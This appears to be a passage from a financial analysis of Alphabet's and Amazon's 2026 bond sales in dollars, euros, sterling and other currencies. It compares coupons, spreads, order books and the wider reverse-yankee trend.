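Hong Kong's monetary authority keeps the Hong Kong dollar within a narrow range against the US dollar, so Alphabet can borrow from investors there with little exchange-rate risk as long as the peg holds. It paid 4.70% on the five-year notes, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Ten days earlier, its US dollar notes due in 2031 were trading at a price that implied a yield of about 5.3%.

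### Did spreading the debt keep costs down?

Borrowing in dollars became more expensive for Alphabet between February and August. The August coupons come from Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*.

| Dollar notes due | February coupon | August coupon | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 |
| 2031 | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 |
| 2033 | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 |
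| 2036 | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 |
| 2046 | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 |
| 2056 | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.725 |
| 2066 | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 |

The yield on Alphabet's 40-year notes rose 75 basis points between February and August, and nearly half of the rise came from a wider spread. Alphabet paid 95 basis points over US Treasury bonds in February and 130 in August, Dina reported, a difference of 35. Higher Treasury yields account for the other 40 or so. The wider spread costs Alphabet $8.75 million a year on the $2.5 billion it borrowed for 40 years.

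If ten-year Treasury yields also rose by about 40 basis points, the spread on the ten-year notes widened by about 25. That is a rough guess, because ten-year and longer yields often move by different amounts. By mid-August the 30-year Treasury yield was at its highest since 2007, according to CFi.CN's *Alphabet首发澳元长债 20年期成本逼近7%* (2026).

Alphabet also paid more to borrow in euros. Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet Returns to Euro Debt Market for Latest AI Megabond Deal* (2026) reported that its May tranches carried wider spreads than those it sold at the same maturities in November 2025. The average new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower offers over its existing bonds, rose from 7.8 to 8.8 basis points. That extra basis point costs Alphabet only €900,000 a year on €9 billion. A general rise in interest rates probably mattered more. Alphabet's older euro notes due in 2034 pay 3.125%, while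 those it sold in May, due the same year, pay 3.625%.

So borrowing in many currencies didn't stop Alphabet's costs from rising. They might have risen further if it had borrowed only in dollars, though the Bank of America figures for autumn 2025 allow only a rough estimate of how much. If the $31.8 billion of foreign notes that Alphabet issued by June had been in dollars, its dollar spread might have been another 4 to 18 basis points wider by August. On the $25 billion it sold that month, that would have added $10 million to $45 million a year in interest.

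The range depends on whether Alphabet's spread responds to the whole group's bonds or only to its own. The true saving was probably even smaller. Even 18 basis points is only about half of the 35 by which the 40-year spread actually widened.

### Why twice a year?

Dina reported that Alphabet told investors in August, through the banks running the sale, that it now planned to use the US bond market twice a year. It sold dollar bonds in February and August, so the next sale would come in early 2027 if it keeps to the same months.

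This probably helped to sell the August bonds. *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the European Central Bank (ECB) blog by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), points out that investors are reluctant to accept today's spread if they expect a wider one soon. A fund that fears another $25 billion of Alphabet bonds next month will either wait or ask for more yield now, but it has less reason to do either if it expects no more dollar bonds for six months. In 2025, one portfolio manager had raised the concern that a hyperscaler might return to the bond market every quarter.

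The twice-a-year plan isn't binding, however, and doesn't limit the size of each sale. Alphabet's capital expenditure could exceed its operating cash flow by $100 billion in 2027. Two sales of $25 billion each would cover about half of that, and the rest would have to come from borrowing in other currencies, new shares or its reserves. Alphabet borrowed abroad four times in November, and continuing to do so would make the plan easier to keep.

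### Fewer orders for each bond

During 2026, investors' orders shrank relative to the amounts on sale. The table shows orders divided by the final size of each sale, except for the early figure for February's sterling sale, which uses the £4.5 billion the banks expected at the time.

| Sale | Early or peak orders | Later or final orders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, sterling, February | 5.3 times | 5.4 times |
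| Alphabet, US dollars, February | 5 times | – |
| Amazon, US dollars, July | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Alphabet, US dollars, August | 4.6 times | – |
| Alphabet, Australian dollars, August | 3.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Amazon, sterling, September | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |

The timing of an order count matters a great deal. Orders for Amazon's July bond sale peaked at $62 billion, according to Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*, but fell to about $40 billion by the end. Comparing one company's peak with another's final total could easily and wrongly suggest that demand had collapsed.

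In November, Alphabet's euro bonds drew more than €17 billion of orders, 2.8 times the €6 billion it raised, according to a memo by the lead banks cited in Kitson (2026), *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*. That is about half the ratio for February's sterling sale, but the century bond inflated the sterling figure. The other four sterling tranches drew orders of about four and a half times their size. Demand for the euro bonds was still strong for a sale held days after Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day fall in value.

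The early totals in Hong Kong and Singapore also included orders from the banks arranging the sale, which placed HK$12.78 billion of the HK$24 billion and S$790 million of the S$2.5 billion. Without those orders, demand was about 1.4 times the minimum size in Hong Kong and 1.1 times in Singapore. More investors may have ordered later in the day. The banks cut the yields by 20 to 30 basis points from their first guidance, which they could hardly have done with so little demand.

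### Amazon follows

Amazon sold bonds in four foreign currencies in 2026. It took the Canadian-dollar record from Alphabet, which still appears to hold the corporate records in sterling and Swiss francs.

| Currency | Alphabet's largest sale | Amazon's sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling | £5.5 billion (February) | £4.25 billion (September) |
| Swiss francs | CHF 3.055 billion (February) | CHF 2.82 billion (May) |
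| Euros | €9 billion (May) | €14.5 billion (March) |
| Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion (May) | C$14 billion (June) |

Alphabet's C$8.5 billion bond sale was the largest corporate bond sale in Canadian history, according to Canadian Lawyer (2026). Amazon broke the record a month later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*. Amazon also set the corporate record in euros before Alphabet's May sale, which fell well short of it.

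Amazon's foreign bond sales were worth roughly $36 billion, almost the same as Alphabet's over the first nine months. By September, Amazon had issued more than $92 billion of bonds in total in 2026, the most of any hyperscaler, according to Now Finance's *亞馬遜丨首次發行英鎊債 傳已獲逾1234億認購* (2026).

Amazon paid a wider spread in sterling than Alphabet had seven months earlier. It paid 53 basis points over gilts on three-year notes and 75 on six-year notes, according to KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*, compared with 45 and 55 for Alphabet. The gap was larger on longer notes, with Amazon paying 90 for 12 years and 93 for 19, while Alphabet had paid 55 for 15 years.

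Some of that difference reflects Amazon's AA credit rating, one step below Alphabet's, and some reflects investors being less enthusiastic by September. Alphabet may also have benefited from selling first, when sterling investors owned hardly any hyperscaler debt. A second sterling sale by Alphabet in September would have helped to separate these causes, but the company does not appear to have made one.

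The yields differed much more than the spreads. According to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026), Amazon's three-year notes yielded about 5.2%. That was 1.1 percentage points more than Alphabet's in February, and higher gilt yields account for about one point of the difference.

Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not seem to have followed. Hyperscalers had raised €23.5 billion by early September, according to GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear the Reverse Yankees* (2026), and Amazon's €14.5 billion and Alphabet's €9 billion account for all of it, so the other three had almost certainly not sold bonds in euros by then. Meta sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in April, and in October it announced plans to raise about $97.5 billion from shares. Microsoft had less need to borrow, since it was the only one of the large technology companies whose operations still brought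 in more cash than it spent in the third quarter.

### An older habit on a larger scale

American companies were selling foreign-currency bonds abroad, known as reverse yankees, long before the AI boom, and such borrowing was already growing quickly when the hyperscalers joined in. International borrowing in euros, including loans, rose by about 30% in 2025 to more than $1.1 trillion, the most since the currency began, according to *The international role of the euro* (2026), an ECB report.

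The Dutch bank ING had predicted that net euro bond supply from technology, media and telecoms companies would be €10 billion in 2025. By October of that year it expected €39 billion. ING's *Why eurozone capital markets offer an advantage* (2025) attributes the increase to American technology companies, which borrowed much more than the bank had foreseen. European telecoms companies normally account for most of the sector's euro bond borrowing.

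By early September 2026, American companies had sold €83.7 billion of bonds in euros that year, known as reverse yankees, according to GlobalCapital. Hyperscalers accounted for 28% of the total. Foreign borrowers' sales of Australian dollar bonds had also surged, to a record A$60 billion or so in 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *Alphabet首发55亿澳元债券 认购超180亿需求强劲* (2026). Alphabet was the first large American technology company to borrow in Australia since Apple in 2016.

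Morningstar attributes the trend partly to cost, arguing that the difference in interest rates makes it cheaper to borrow in euros and swap the money into dollars. But the price of the swap cancels that difference, so any saving has to come from a narrower spread or a favourable swap price. Sven Wagner of the fund manager Swisscanto told Morningstar that Amazon's franc bonds paid about the same spread as its euro bonds and a clearly wider one than its dollar bonds. Unless swap prices were unusually favourable, Amazon was paying extra to reach Swiss investors.

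### If every hyperscaler uses the same currencies

A company borrows in several markets so that it can still raise money when one of them is closed, and because it hopes that a rise in its spread in one market won't raise it in the others. The events of 2026 support the first reason much better than the second.

The best evidence on spreads comes from Duquerroy and colleagues, who tracked the euro bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft until 20 August. The average spread on these bonds rose on news of higher AI spending and more bond sales, while spreads for other companies rated AA to BBB stayed stable. European investors were therefore reacting to these three companies, not to a general fall in corporate bond prices.

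Duquerroy and colleagues found that investors were asking for wider spreads at every maturity, which a change in the mix of bonds can't explain. The mix could still account for part of the rise in the average spread. Hyperscalers sell longer bonds than most companies do, and longer bonds usually pay wider spreads, so each large sale can raise the average even if no existing bond loses value.

Alphabet's spreads widened in other markets over roughly the same period. The spread on its 40-year dollar notes rose by 35 basis points between February and August, and the spread on the century bond rose by about 20 basis points by July. These figures cover different maturities and dates, so they don't show how closely the markets moved together, but they suggest that lenders in London and Frankfurt worry about the same capital expenditure as lenders in New York.

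BNP Paribas predicted that spreads on investment-grade bonds would widen by six basis points in euros and seven in dollars by the end of 2026, and that hyperscalers would sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* (2026). The spread forecast covers all investment-grade borrowers, whose euro spreads had been steady until then.

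Access to bond markets has held up better. Amazon had trouble attracting orders in dollars in July, but in September it raised £4.25 billion in sterling, a market it had never used. Alphabet raised at least $13 billion in four currencies within three weeks of its worst day on the stock market. French, German and Dutch investors are said to prefer European borrowers to American ones, GlobalCapital noted, so a sale there reaches some different funds from a sale in New York.

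This has not hurt European companies so far. In the week of US Labor Day in September, investors ordered about 3.4 times the amount of euro bonds that European borrowers offered, and about three times the amount that American borrowers offered. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as hyperscalers.

There is still a limit to how much more hyperscaler debt investors can buy. According to Duquerroy and colleagues, hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the increase in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. Hyperscaler bonds made up just over 1% of the main euro corporate indices in August, so most funds were probably far from their limits on any one company, though closer to any limit on technology companies as a group.
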